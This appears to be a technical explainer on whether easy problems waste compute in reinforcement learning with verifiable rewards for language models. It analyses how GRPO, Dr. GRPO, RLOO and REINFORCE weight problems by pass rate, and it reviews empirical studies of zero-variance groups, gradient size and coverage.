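# Do Easy Problems Waste Updates in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models?

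## What do the two hypotheses about easy problems say?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known final answer or programming tasks with unit tests. The model attempts a problem, the program returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes correct attempts more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open language models, introduced the name. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly took its rewards from a second model that predicted human preferences, which RLVR replaces with the checking program.

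As a model improves, there are more training problems that it solves on nearly every attempt. These problems still take computing time, because the model has to write out a full solution before a program can check the answer. Some researchers therefore drop them or use them less, while others hold that the model still benefits from training on them.

### One step of training

A training step begins with a batch of problems. For each problem, the model writes a group of complete solution attempts, called rollouts, often 8 or 16. The rollouts differ because the model picks each next piece of text at random, according to the probabilities it computes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used batches of 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, so each step required writing and checking 768 solutions.

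The program gives every rollout a reward, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, signed weights that set how strongly and in which direction each rollout changes the model. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the advantage depends on how a rollout's reward compares with the average of its group. If six of eight rollouts are correct, the update modestly raises the probability of each correct one and more strongly lowers the probability of each wrong one. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem adds nothing to the update, although the model had to write all eight solutions. The same happens when all eight are wrong. Groups of either kind are called zero-variance groups.

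### How a problem becomes easy

The pass rate of a problem, written p, is the probability that the current model solves it in one attempt, so it depends on both the problem and the model. Researchers estimate it by sampling several attempts, called rollouts. Seven correct rollouts out of eight suggest a pass rate near 0.88. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had the small model Qwen3-1.7B attempt each of 37,970 competition-style mathematics problems eight times before any training. The model solved 17.1% of the problems every time and never solved 34.3%. The dataset's difficulty labels, which come from a stronger model, identified only about a third of the problems on which the small model's eight rollouts were all correct or all wrong.

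A group of G rollouts has zero variance with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight rollouts, that is under 1% at p = 0.5, about 66% at p = 0.95 and 92% at p = 0.99.

According to *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), problems typically go from unsolved to solved during training, passing through a stretch where the pass rate p is around 0.5. When p = 0.1, a group of eight rollouts has a 57% chance of containing at least one correct rollout, and when it does, the update makes that kind of solution more likely. At p = 0.5, nearly every group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts, so the problem contributes to training almost every time it is sampled. By p = 0.95, about two-thirds of groups contain only correct rollouts.

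A problem can also become easy without the model training on it. In Koyluoglu's runs of 250 steps, the average problem came up between 0.03 and 0.21 times, yet accuracy on 500 problems kept out of training rose from 37.5% to as much as 42.9%. Learning from one problem evidently helps the model solve others. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, reports that the number of problems with only correct rollouts keeps growing over a run, so fewer problems in each batch contribute to the update. For the same reason, *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) re-estimates difficulty throughout training.

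Easy problems can also become hard again. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that long training on hard problems made models forget how to solve easy ones.

### The two claims

The signal-efficiency hypothesis is that correct solutions to easy problems are mostly redundant, so down-weighting these problems gives equal or better results with less compute. The signal-loss hypothesis is that easy problems still carry useful signal, so down-weighting them hurts performance. Down-weighting here means reducing a problem's influence in any way, whether by giving it a smaller weight in the loss (the quantity that the update minimizes), generating fewer rollouts for it, sampling it less often or removing it.

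These names are only labels, and research papers rarely use them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), for instance, uses "signal loss" differently, to mean that the gradient vanishes when all rollouts for a problem get the same reward.

Khatri and colleagues argue for signal efficiency on the grounds that a problem that has become too easy for a model usually stays easy, so its rollouts keep using compute while adding almost nothing to the update. When they permanently removed every problem whose pass rate had reached 0.9, their fitted curve levelled off at a higher accuracy. They later removed design choices from their finished recipe one at a time, and most of the resulting variants ended at a similar accuracy and differed mainly in speed. The evidence that filtering raises final accuracy is therefore weaker than the evidence that it saves compute. Developers have also acted on the idea, though this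 is practical experience rather than a controlled comparison. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering passes that remove the easiest problems as the model improves, and lists overly easy problems among three usual causes of stalled training.

One argument for signal loss is that a model with a pass rate of 0.97 on a problem still makes mistakes, and those mistakes show what it has left to learn. Kim, Shrestha and Ross (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, argue that these failures are informative but that ordinary sampling rarely produces them. Baroian and Berger (2026), in *Prompt Replay*, add that if training leaves out solved problems, nothing in its objective penalizes the model for getting worse at them. Even small gradients on easy problems could keep the model from forgetting what it knows.

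The two hypotheses lead to different predictions for each kind of down-weighting:

| Change to training | Signal-efficiency hypothesis | Signal-loss hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Remove easy problems | Accuracy holds or rises, and their rollouts become free for other problems | Accuracy falls, probably first on problems like the removed ones |
| Sample them less | Most of the same saving at no cost in accuracy | A smaller fall, which grows as visits become rarer |
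| Give them a smaller loss weight | Equal or better accuracy per update, but no saving in rollouts | Accuracy falls even though the model generates the same rollouts |

Removing easy problems does not cleanly test whether they are useful. If the batch size stays fixed, other problems take their place, so a better result shows only that the replacements were more useful. The easy problems may still have helped. Changing the loss weights keeps the same set of problems but changes the size of the whole update, as does changing the mix of problems. In one of Koyluoglu's set-ups, the best learning rate (the size of each parameter change) was eight times higher when sampling favoured problems with mixed results than when it was uniform. An experiment that uses one learning rate for both methods can therefore favour either.

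Both claims can also be true, for different problems. Under GRPO, a problem contributes no reward signal while p = 1, so the dispute is about problems that the model solves often but not always, and about what happens if the model starts failing a problem it used to solve. Studies also define "easy" differently. Khatri and colleagues set the cutoff at p = 0.9, whereas Kim and colleagues study problems that the model solved in 31 of 32 attempts (p ≈ 0.97). A finding that problems above 0.97 are safe to drop would be weak evidence about problems at 0.8.

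### Redundant in what sense?

A batch may contain too many easy problems (redundancy between problems), or a single problem may receive too many correct rollouts (redundancy within a problem).

To reduce redundancy between problems, a trainer can skip whole problems before the model writes anything, which saves generation but loses the rare wrong rollouts. To reduce redundancy within a problem, the trainer can keep the problem but use fewer of its correct rollouts. At p = 0.9, a group of 16 contains on average 14.4 correct rollouts and 1.6 wrong ones, and an update could use all the wrong ones and only a few of the correct ones.

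Thinning the correct rollouts saves little generation, because the model has to write a rollout before anyone can tell whether it is correct. Sampling fewer rollouts saves more, but it makes failures harder to catch. At a pass rate of 31/32, a group of 16 has a 40% chance of containing a mistake, while a group of 8 has a 22% chance. How much the surplus correct rollouts matter depends on how much the model learns from each part of the training signal, the reinforcement of correct rollouts and the penalty on wrong ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) study the two parts separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*.

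### Better at what?

Ordinary accuracy, or pass@1, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts does. For one problem with pass rate p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a p = 0.05 chance of solving a problem on each try, it solves the problem at least once in 32 tries about 81% of the time, since $1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$. For a whole benchmark, evaluators compute pass@k for each problem and then average the results. Putting the average accuracy into the formula instead can give the wrong answer. For example, if a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@k is 50% for every k, but the formula would give $1 - 0.5^k$.

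The value of improving on easy problems depends on the measure. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 adds five points to pass@1 and lifts pass@32 from 81% to 97%. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 also adds five points to pass@1 but practically nothing to pass@32, which was already close to 100%. However, it raises the chance of solving the problem in all of 16 attempts, $p^{16}$, from 19% to 44%, which matters a lot to someone who needs a dependable model.

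Koyluoglu found that, compared with uniform sampling, a curriculum favouring problems with mixed results raised average accuracy by 0.64 points and the share of problems solved in all 16 attempts by 0.89 points. The share solved at least once was 0.42 points lower, a difference within noise. Most problems that became fully reliable were ones the untrained model had already solved 12 to 15 times out of 16. The curriculum drew mainly on training problems that the untrained model solved three to five times out of eight, so practice on harder problems can apparently improve reliability on easy ones.

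### Four meanings of "efficiency"

A claim that a method is more efficient can refer to its gain per update, per rollout, or per hour of computing, or to its final performance after long training. A method can improve on one of these measures while doing worse on another.

Dynamic sampling, the technique in *DAPO*, can improve accuracy for a given number of updates, but it uses more rollouts. It keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch of mixed groups and discards the rest. In Koyluoglu's comparison, each update trained on eight problems with eight rollouts each. After 250 updates, dynamic sampling reached 42.5% accuracy, against 40.2% for uniform sampling, but it generated 137 rollouts per step instead of 64. Uniform sampling with 128 rollouts per step, arranged as four problems with 32 rollouts each, reached 41.6%, so roughly equalizing the rollout budgets removed more than half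 of the advantage. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* puts the rollouts needed for dynamic sampling at up to seven times those of standard GRPO.

Training time is not proportional to the number of rollouts either. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that generation took at least half of the training time for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If the share is exactly half, halving the rollouts shortens training by only a quarter. Extra rollouts may also add proportionally less time, because in some systems every step waits for the few longest solutions anyway; *DAPO* makes this point in defence of dynamic sampling. Koyluoglu's curriculum also needs an initial measurement of the whole problem pool, outside the training run. This takes 303,760 rollouts, about 19 times as many as one of the 16,000-rollout runs uses. Many runs can share that measurement, but a single run would never save enough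 rollouts to make up for it.

To separate speed from final performance, Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the pass rate $R_C$ on held-out problems after an amount of compute C:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that training approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A method that improves B or $C_{\text{mid}}$ approaches the same ceiling with less compute, while one that increases A raises the ceiling itself. Baroian and Berger's method reuses problems of medium difficulty. It improved accuracy faster than the baseline at first and then converged with it, which they attribute to overly aggressive settings.

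The better method can change with the rollout budget. In Koyluoglu's experiments, uniform sampling reached 40.5% accuracy with 4,000 rollouts, while the curriculum needed 8,000. Uniform sampling then levelled off at 41.6%, and only the curriculum got past 42%.

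## How much weight do standard algorithms give to easy problems?

Sampling every problem equally often does not give them equal weight in training. The advantage formula determines how strongly each problem affects the model's update. With rewards of 0 and 1, this effect depends heavily on the pass rate p, so part of the dispute about easy problems can be settled with algebra.

### From rewards to a weight

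Let y be a rollout, r its reward and $\pi_\theta(y)$ the probability that a model with parameters θ writes it. The score of the rollout, $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the probability of y fastest. By a standard result, the gradient of the pass rate is the average of reward times score:

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}[r\,s]$$

Wrong rollouts have r = 0 and drop out of this average, which leaves $\nabla p = p\,\mu_+$, where $\mu_+$ is the mean score of the correct rollouts. The wrong rollouts still matter, because the probabilities of all possible rollouts add up to 1. A change that makes some of them more probable has to make others less probable, so the average score over all rollouts is zero. With $\mu_-$ for the mean score of the wrong rollouts, this means $p\,\mu_+ + (1-p)\,\mu_- = 0$. Solving for $\mu_-$ gives $\mu_+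 = (1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, and so

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

The difference in brackets contrasts correct solutions with wrong ones. The factor p(1−p) is the variance of the reward, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.029 at p = 0.97. This factor is small for an easy problem because nearly all rollouts are correct, so the average correct rollout hardly differs from the average rollout.

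Most algorithms replace the reward with an advantage of the form $A = c(p)(r - b)$. Here b is a baseline, a reference value that the algorithm subtracts from the reward, and c(p) is a factor that depends on the pass rate. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, use this form to compare more than twenty algorithms. Since the average score is zero, subtracting b changes nothing on average, and the expected gradient is

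$$\mathbb{E}[A\,s] = c(p)\,p(1-p)\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Only c(p) can make the expected update favour one level of difficulty over another.

### Four common formulas

Plain REINFORCE (1992) uses the reward itself as the advantage. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts in the group. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, and GRPO also divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that RLOO and Dr. GRPO advantages differ only by a constant factor of G/(G−1), where G is the group size. A small change in the learning rate cancels this factor, which is 8/7 for a group of eight.

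The positive gradient mass of a problem is the share of its rollouts that are correct, p, times the advantage each correct rollout receives. In REINFORCE that advantage is 1, so the mass is p. In Dr. GRPO the advantage is 1−p, so the mass is p(1−p). In GRPO the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so the mass is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. These formulas assume a group large enough for its mean reward to equal p. The last column of the table also assumes that both problems have the same contrast between correct and wrong rollouts.

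| Algorithm | Advantage | Positive gradient mass | Mass at p = 0.9 relative to p = 0.5 | Expected update at p = 0.9 relative to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | r | p | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| RLOO | r minus the mean of the other rollouts | p(1−p) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Dr. GRPO | r minus the group mean | p(1−p) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| GRPO | r minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation | √(p(1−p)) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

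RLOO, Dr. GRPO and GRPO all put less weight on a problem the model solves 90% of the time than on one it solves 50% of the time. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) think this is reasonable because easy problems bring diminishing returns and gradients from hard ones are unreliable.

### Why the figure for REINFORCE misleads

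REINFORCE has the same expected update as Dr. GRPO, even though most of its positive mass goes to successes on easy problems. On an easy problem, this large mass multiplies a mean score close to zero, and the individual updates mostly cancel out over many samples.

The scores of different rollouts do not cancel completely in a finite sample. A solution runs to thousands of tokens (word fragments), most of which have little to do with whether the answer is right. If the part of the score that comes from these irrelevant tokens has the same average squared size N in every rollout, each rollout adds noise with variance pN to a REINFORCE update and p(1−p)N to a Dr. GRPO update. The variance is therefore twice as large for REINFORCE at p = 0.5, ten times as large at 0.9 and 33 times as large at 0.97. At p = 1, the REINFORCE update is pure noise and makes whichever solutions the model happened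 to write more probable.

Decugis and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on competitive programming problems separately with REINFORCE and Dr. GRPO. On LiveCodeBench v6, the starting model solved 15.2% of problems in one attempt. REINFORCE raised this to 29.4% and Dr. GRPO to 37.4%. On an earlier version of the benchmark, REINFORCE lowered pass@100 slightly, from 71.2% to 69.8%, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 80.6%.

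Noise is probably only part of the explanation. These runs used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter, so equal expected gradients do not guarantee equal expected updates. Decugis and colleagues also found that weighting successes above failures makes a model's outputs less varied, because training keeps reinforcing the few kinds of solution the model already produces most often. In either case, the extra weight on easy problems adds no information about how to solve them.

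The baseline that minimizes noise is the average reward weighted by how strongly each rollout moves the model, $b^* = \mathbb{E}[r\|s\|^2]/\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]$, where $s$ is the rollout's score (the gradient of its log-probability). It equals the pass rate $p$ only if correct and wrong rollouts have scores of similar size. Wrong solutions are often longer, which can make their scores larger.

### A group with seven correct rollouts

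When seven of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8$, or about 0.33. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of 0.125/0.33 ≈ +0.38 and the wrong one −0.875/0.33 ≈ −2.65. In Dr. GRPO, the advantages are +0.125 and −0.875. Under both algorithms, the wrong rollout's advantage equals those of the seven correct rollouts combined in magnitude, so the wrong rollout gets half of the group's total weight.

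In a group with four correct and four wrong rollouts, GRPO advantages are +1 and −1, so the correct rollouts have a total weight of 4, against 2.65 in the seven-to-one group. Bay and Yearick give the general rule. If k of G rollouts are correct, the GRPO update from the group is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the mean scores of the group's correct and wrong rollouts. For Dr. GRPO the multiplier is σ² instead of σ.

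Zero-variance groups further reduce the weight GRPO gives easy problems. A group of eight contains both correct and incorrect answers about 99% of the time at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.9 and 22% at p = 0.97. When σ is averaged over all possible groups of eight, GRPO's weight at p = 0.9 is 0.45 of its weight at p = 0.5, compared with 0.6 under the large-group formula. At p = 0.97 it is 0.16 instead of 0.34. Dr. GRPO's ratios do not depend on group size, because the average of σ² is p(1−p) times a factor that is the same for every p. With groups of eight, the two algorithms therefore treat easy problems more alike than the large-group formulas imply (at p = 0.9, the ratio is 0.45 for GRPO and 0.36 for Dr. GRPO). GRPO needs groups of 36 rollouts to get within 5% of the large-group weight at p = 0.9, but only 11 at p = 0.5.

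Bay and Yearick applied these formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. The model solved 7.2% of the problems every time and never solved 4.0%. The share of groups with zero variance would be 44% with groups of eight and 17% with groups of 64. In the large-group limit, problems with a pass rate below 0.1 or above 0.9 would receive 13.9% of the gradient mass under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. The simulation used 6,000 artificial problems, each with a single parameter, so nothing learned on one could help with another. These shares include very hard problems as well as very easy ones, so the very easy ones alone received less.

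### Does GRPO favour easy problems or neglect them?

Published descriptions of GRPO seem to contradict each other about how much weight it gives easy problems. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO partly to remove a "question-level difficulty bias," in which dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that are too easy or too hard. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) likewise criticizes GRPO for overemphasizing problems that the model already solves. But according to *MCPO* (2026), GRPO's weight peaks at a success rate of p = 0.5 and falls to zero for mastered problems. *DARO* (2025) describes the same pattern and warns that the model may forget how to solve simple problems.

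The two sides measure different things. Critics of the division consider c(p), the factor that multiplies the gradient of the pass rate. For GRPO it is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at p = 0.9 and 5.9 at p = 0.97. But the gradient of the pass rate already contains the factor p(1−p), which shrinks faster than c(p) grows. *MCPO* and *DARO* consider the product of the two factors, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. So GRPO gives easy problems more relative weight than Dr. GRPO does, but still less than it gives problems of medium difficulty.

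*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, argues that nearly decided problems get larger advantages, using the example of a group with seven correct rollouts and one wrong one. The wrong rollout's advantage is 2.65 in size, compared with 1 for each rollout in an even split. But the seven correct rollouts have advantages of only 0.38 each, so the average size over the group is 0.66, which is smaller than in an even split.

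The division also changes the training objective. Dr. GRPO maximizes the average pass rate, whereas GRPO, as Heckel and colleagues explain, maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is a problem's pass rate. This function is steepest near 0 and 1. Raising a problem's pass rate from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.19 to GRPO's objective, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.10. The two gains count equally in Dr. GRPO's objective. GRPO therefore rewards making a model fully reliable on problems it usually solves, even though those problems produce smaller updates than problems of medium difficulty.

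Solution length can also affect how much weight a problem gets. The original GRPO loss divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. Liu and colleagues identify this as a separate source of bias towards short correct answers. If easy problems have shorter solutions, each token in those solutions gets more weight. Dr. GRPO also removes this division.

### How much progress can one step make?

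A weight on the gradient is not yet a measure of learning. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, connect the two. When a model takes a small step along the gradient with learning rate β, its expected reward J rises by about $\beta\|\nabla J\|^2$. For a single problem under RLOO, they prove that

$$\|\nabla J\|^2 \le \mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]\; p(1-p).$$

The maximum gain from one step is therefore proportional to the variance of the reward. If scores are equally large on two problems with pass rates of p = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the maximum for the first is 36% of the maximum for the second. Under GRPO, the maximum doesn't depend on the variance, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the average squared advantage 1 whatever the pass rate. Foster and colleagues note that several teams replicating DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained with GRPO, got much better results without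 the division.

The proof assumes that the size of the scores is uncorrelated with the size of the advantages. Using the bound to rank problems requires the stronger assumption that scores are about equally large on easy and hard problems. Baroian and Berger state a similar assumption in their derivation. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) splits the size of the GRPO gradient into $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and a term that depends on the scores, and the algebra allows that second term to vary. A token that the model was nearly certain to write has a score close to zero, so confident solutions to easy problems may produce small gradients. Longer solutions may produce larger gradients because the scores of more tokens are added together. Only measurements of gradients can show which effect is larger.

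An upper bound doesn't guarantee progress on medium problems either. *MMR1* (2025) gives a lower bound, in which the expected improvement from one update is at least proportional to the reward variance. But the proof assumes that the squared gradient is at least proportional to the variance, and this assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The formula for ∇p gives a squared gradient of $p^2(1-p)^2\,\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|^2$. If the contrast between correct and wrong rollouts stays fixed, this shrinks with the square of the variance, and the assumption fails as p approaches 1. Progress at p = 0.9 would then be 13% of progress at p = 0.5. The case against easy problems could therefore be stronger than the upper bound suggests, provided the contrast does not grow as problems become easier.

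The more serious limitation is that ranking problems this way measures only how much a step helps on the problem that produced it. In a run on software engineering tasks, Decugis and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 44% to 74% on the training tasks and from 44% to 77% on tasks the model had never trained on. As in Koyluoglu's runs, most of the improvement evidently came from transfer between problems. A trainer cannot tell from reward variance whether training on an easy problem will help the model solve others.

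### Counting bits

Information theory gives another reason to expect little from easy problems. A binary reward reveals more when it is harder to predict, and on average it carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.9 and 0.19 at p = 0.97. At p = 0.97 a correct rollout carries 0.04 bits and a wrong one about 5, so the 3% of rollouts that fail supply almost four fifths of the information. This fits the signal-efficiency hypothesis as far as correct solutions are concerned. It also fits the argument that rare failures on easy problems are worth having.

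Bits are a poor measure of reinforcement learning as a whole, though. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of text and gets information from every token, while a reward gives at most 1 bit for an entire solution. Yet reinforcement learning can improve a model markedly within a few hundred steps, plausibly because most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to any particular task, whereas the reward depends only on success. Training a model to imitate its own correct solutions also gives it a target for every token, but this tends to work less well than reinforcement learning.

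This objection is weaker for two problems in the same training run, since both rewards measure success. Even so, the number of bits does not determine how useful they are. A mistake that the model makes on 3% of attempts at an easy problem may also lead to wrong answers on many harder ones.

### Are group-relative advantages biased towards easy problems?

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize GRPO and related algorithms for a different reason. They compare the advantage a rollout receives, which is its reward minus the group mean, with the advantage it would receive if the algorithm knew the true pass rate, p. They prove that in mixed groups, the only ones they consider, advantages are on average too high when p is above 0.5 and too low when p is below 0.5.

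A mixed group of eight has at most seven correct rollouts, so its mean cannot exceed 0.875. If the true pass rate is 0.9, every mixed group's mean is too low, and the average is 0.82. A correct rollout then gets an advantage of about +0.17 instead of +0.10, and a wrong one gets −0.79 instead of −0.90. On easy problems, the algorithm therefore rewards correct rollouts too much and penalizes wrong ones too little. Yang and colleagues also show that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. They conclude that a model can exploit easy questions too much during training and learn too little from hard ones.

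That conclusion does not follow from the theorem alone, because the theorem leaves out the groups in which all rollouts are correct. At p = 0.9, a correct rollout has a 48% chance of being in a group where the other seven are also correct, which makes its advantage zero. With those groups included, its average advantage is 0.0875, which is 7/8 of the true value. The same factor applies to wrong rollouts and at every pass rate, and it is the constant that separates Dr. GRPO from RLOO. Yang and colleagues themselves state that the error averages to zero over all groups. The theorem describes an uneven distribution of the weight on an easy problem, with too much in some groups and none in others.

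The bias can become real if the trainer changes how often mixed groups occur. Suppose the trainer keeps drawing new groups of eight for each problem until one is mixed. Under Dr. GRPO, the weight of a problem at p = 0.9 relative to one at p = 0.5 then rises from 0.36 to 0.63. Dynamic sampling avoids this by replacing each unmixed group with a group from another problem. It replaces easy problems more often, so the ratio stays at 0.36.

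### Which algorithms mainly reward easy successes?

The criticism that easy problems waste updates applies to methods that weight every correct solution equally and ignore wrong ones, such as plain REINFORCE and rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate all of its own correct solutions. With these methods, most contributions to the update come from problems the model already solves, although on average those contributions nearly cancel. The criticism would apply even more to an advantage of (r−p)/(1−p), one of the rules that Decugis and colleagues list. Its expected update is proportional to the success rate p, so a problem the model solves 90% of the time counts 1.8 times as much as one it solves 50% of the time.

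RLOO, Dr. GRPO and GRPO all give the most weight to problems with a pass rate of p = 0.5, and they split that weight evenly between correct and wrong rollouts. GRPO gives easy problems the most weight of the three, because dividing by the standard deviation restores some of the weight they would otherwise lose. Among newer rules, MaxRL and F-GRPO shift weight towards harder problems, while FADE shifts its focus as the model's average pass rate changes.

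Easy problems can make up most of the total weight in a batch even when each one has a low weight. If 80% of the problems have a pass rate of 0.9 and the rest have a pass rate of 0.5, the easy ones account for 59% of the total weight under Dr. GRPO and 64% under GRPO with groups of eight. Whether easy problems dominate a training run therefore depends as much on how many there are as on the formula.

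## Do easy problems dominate training in practice?

Researchers use training logs to find out how many easy problems a batch contains, because the formulas don't determine that number. They count the groups in which every rollout is correct and those in which every rollout is wrong.

### Too hard at first, too easy later

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 math problems, with eight rollouts per problem. During roughly the first 70 steps, the model failed most problems, and the share of all-wrong groups peaked near 95%. From then to about step 600, more than 40% of rollouts at times came from mixed groups. Later, all-correct groups rose to about 40% while all-wrong groups hovered around 20%, and by step 1,000 only about 20% of rollouts still produced a gradient. (These are rough readings of fluctuating curves, so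 they don't add up to 100%.) Easy problems wasted more rollouts than hard ones only late in the run.

More rollouts per problem would recover some of this signal but would take more compute. Li and colleagues show that a model with probability $p$ of solving a problem needs on average $1/p + 1/(1-p) - 1$ rollouts to produce both a correct and a wrong answer. That is 3 rollouts at p = 0.5, 10 at p = 0.9 and 33 at p = 0.97.

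*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a GRPO run on MATH, a collection of competition problems, the share of zero-variance groups rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. The paper does not separate all-correct groups from all-wrong ones, so easy problems may account for only part of that share. The average over the whole run was 59%. If pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected share would be 2/9, or 22%, so far more problems had pass rates near 0 or 1 than an even spread would give.

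Average accuracy doesn't show how many problems are too easy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-4B's accuracy on DAPO-Math-17K rose from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps, then levelled off between 50% and 54%. At 50% accuracy, fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts would have zero reward variance if every problem had a pass rate of 0.5, but all of them would if the model always solved half the problems and never solved the rest. Part of the low early accuracy also had little to do with mathematics, since 41% of the first rollouts contained no valid final answer, compared with 3% later.

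The share of problems that produce mixed groups depends on the starting model as well as the dataset. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight rollouts per problem from two popular collections. They got both correct and incorrect rollouts for 46.9% of problems in one collection and 27.1% in the other. In *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026), a small model already trained on a stronger model's solutions began with many mixed groups, but their share dropped sharply partway through training, probably because the model had mastered many of the problems.

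Some training sets are mostly easy from the first step. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), when reinforcement learning began, the model got all eight rollouts right for 57% to 76% of texts across three text-classification tasks. On one of these tasks, accuracy on the hard texts still rose from about 8% to 23% during training, while accuracy on the easy ones stayed around 93%.

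Errors by the checking program distort all of these counts. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 hard problems and had other language models regrade its rollouts. Early in training, 50% of the problems had no correct rollout according to the program, but only 35% had none according to the language models. By the end of training, the program had rejected at least one correct rollout for 46.7% of the problems. Such errors can also make an easy problem look informative. If all eight rollouts for a problem are correct but the program rejects one over its formatting, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65.

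### Larger gradients on easier problems

Counting groups shows where the signal is missing, but not where it is strong. Nguyen and colleagues investigated this in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* by comparing training on problems of different difficulty. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, estimated each problem's pass rate under the trained model from 64 rollouts, and discarded the problems it never solved. They split the rest into subsets by difficulty and trained a separate model on each, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem.

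Reward rose quickly on the easier subsets and barely moved on the harder ones, even when the model trained only on the harder ones. Gradients were also larger on the easier subsets. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that easy problems dominate the gradient in mixed training and lead the model to keep improving on them. They call this primacy bias, meaning that a model relies on what it learned first and improves most on problems where that already works.

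This result seems to contradict the formulas, which give easy problems less weight than problems of medium difficulty. But GRPO's weight, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is also small for hard problems. It is 0.46 at p = 0.7 and 0.22 at p = 0.05. If the "easy" subsets began at moderate pass rates and the "hard" ones close to zero, the measured gradients match the formula. Nguyen and colleagues do not give the starting pass rates, so their result cannot show that problems near p = 1 dominate training.

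Their way of ranking problems also favours the result. They measured difficulty after a full training run, so the easy subsets include any problems that the starting model often failed but learned to solve during that run. The model can be expected to learn those again in a second run. The hard subsets contain problems on which the model was still weak after the first run.

Which problems dominate training also depends on the algorithm. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which gives harder problems more weight and produced larger gradients on them. MaxRL also left fewer training problems without a correct rollout than GRPO and RLOO did. Decugis and colleagues, however, found that easier prompts move more during training.

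### What happened to coverage

Nguyen and colleagues then measured each model's pass@128, which they call coverage. After 512 training steps, it stood as follows on three mathematics benchmarks (in %):

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 |
| Full dataset | 67.87 | 48.83 | 93.24 |
| Hard only | 69.87 | 52.98 | 94.51 |
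| Easy only | 66.38 | 49.18 | 92.47 |

Training on easy problems alone lowered coverage on all three benchmarks, by 1.8 to 4.7 points. Training on hard problems alone left coverage nearly unchanged. The 0.2-point gain on MATH-500 is one problem out of 500, and each figure comes from a single run, so the table is weak evidence that hard problems expand what a model can solve, though it is better evidence that they preserve coverage.

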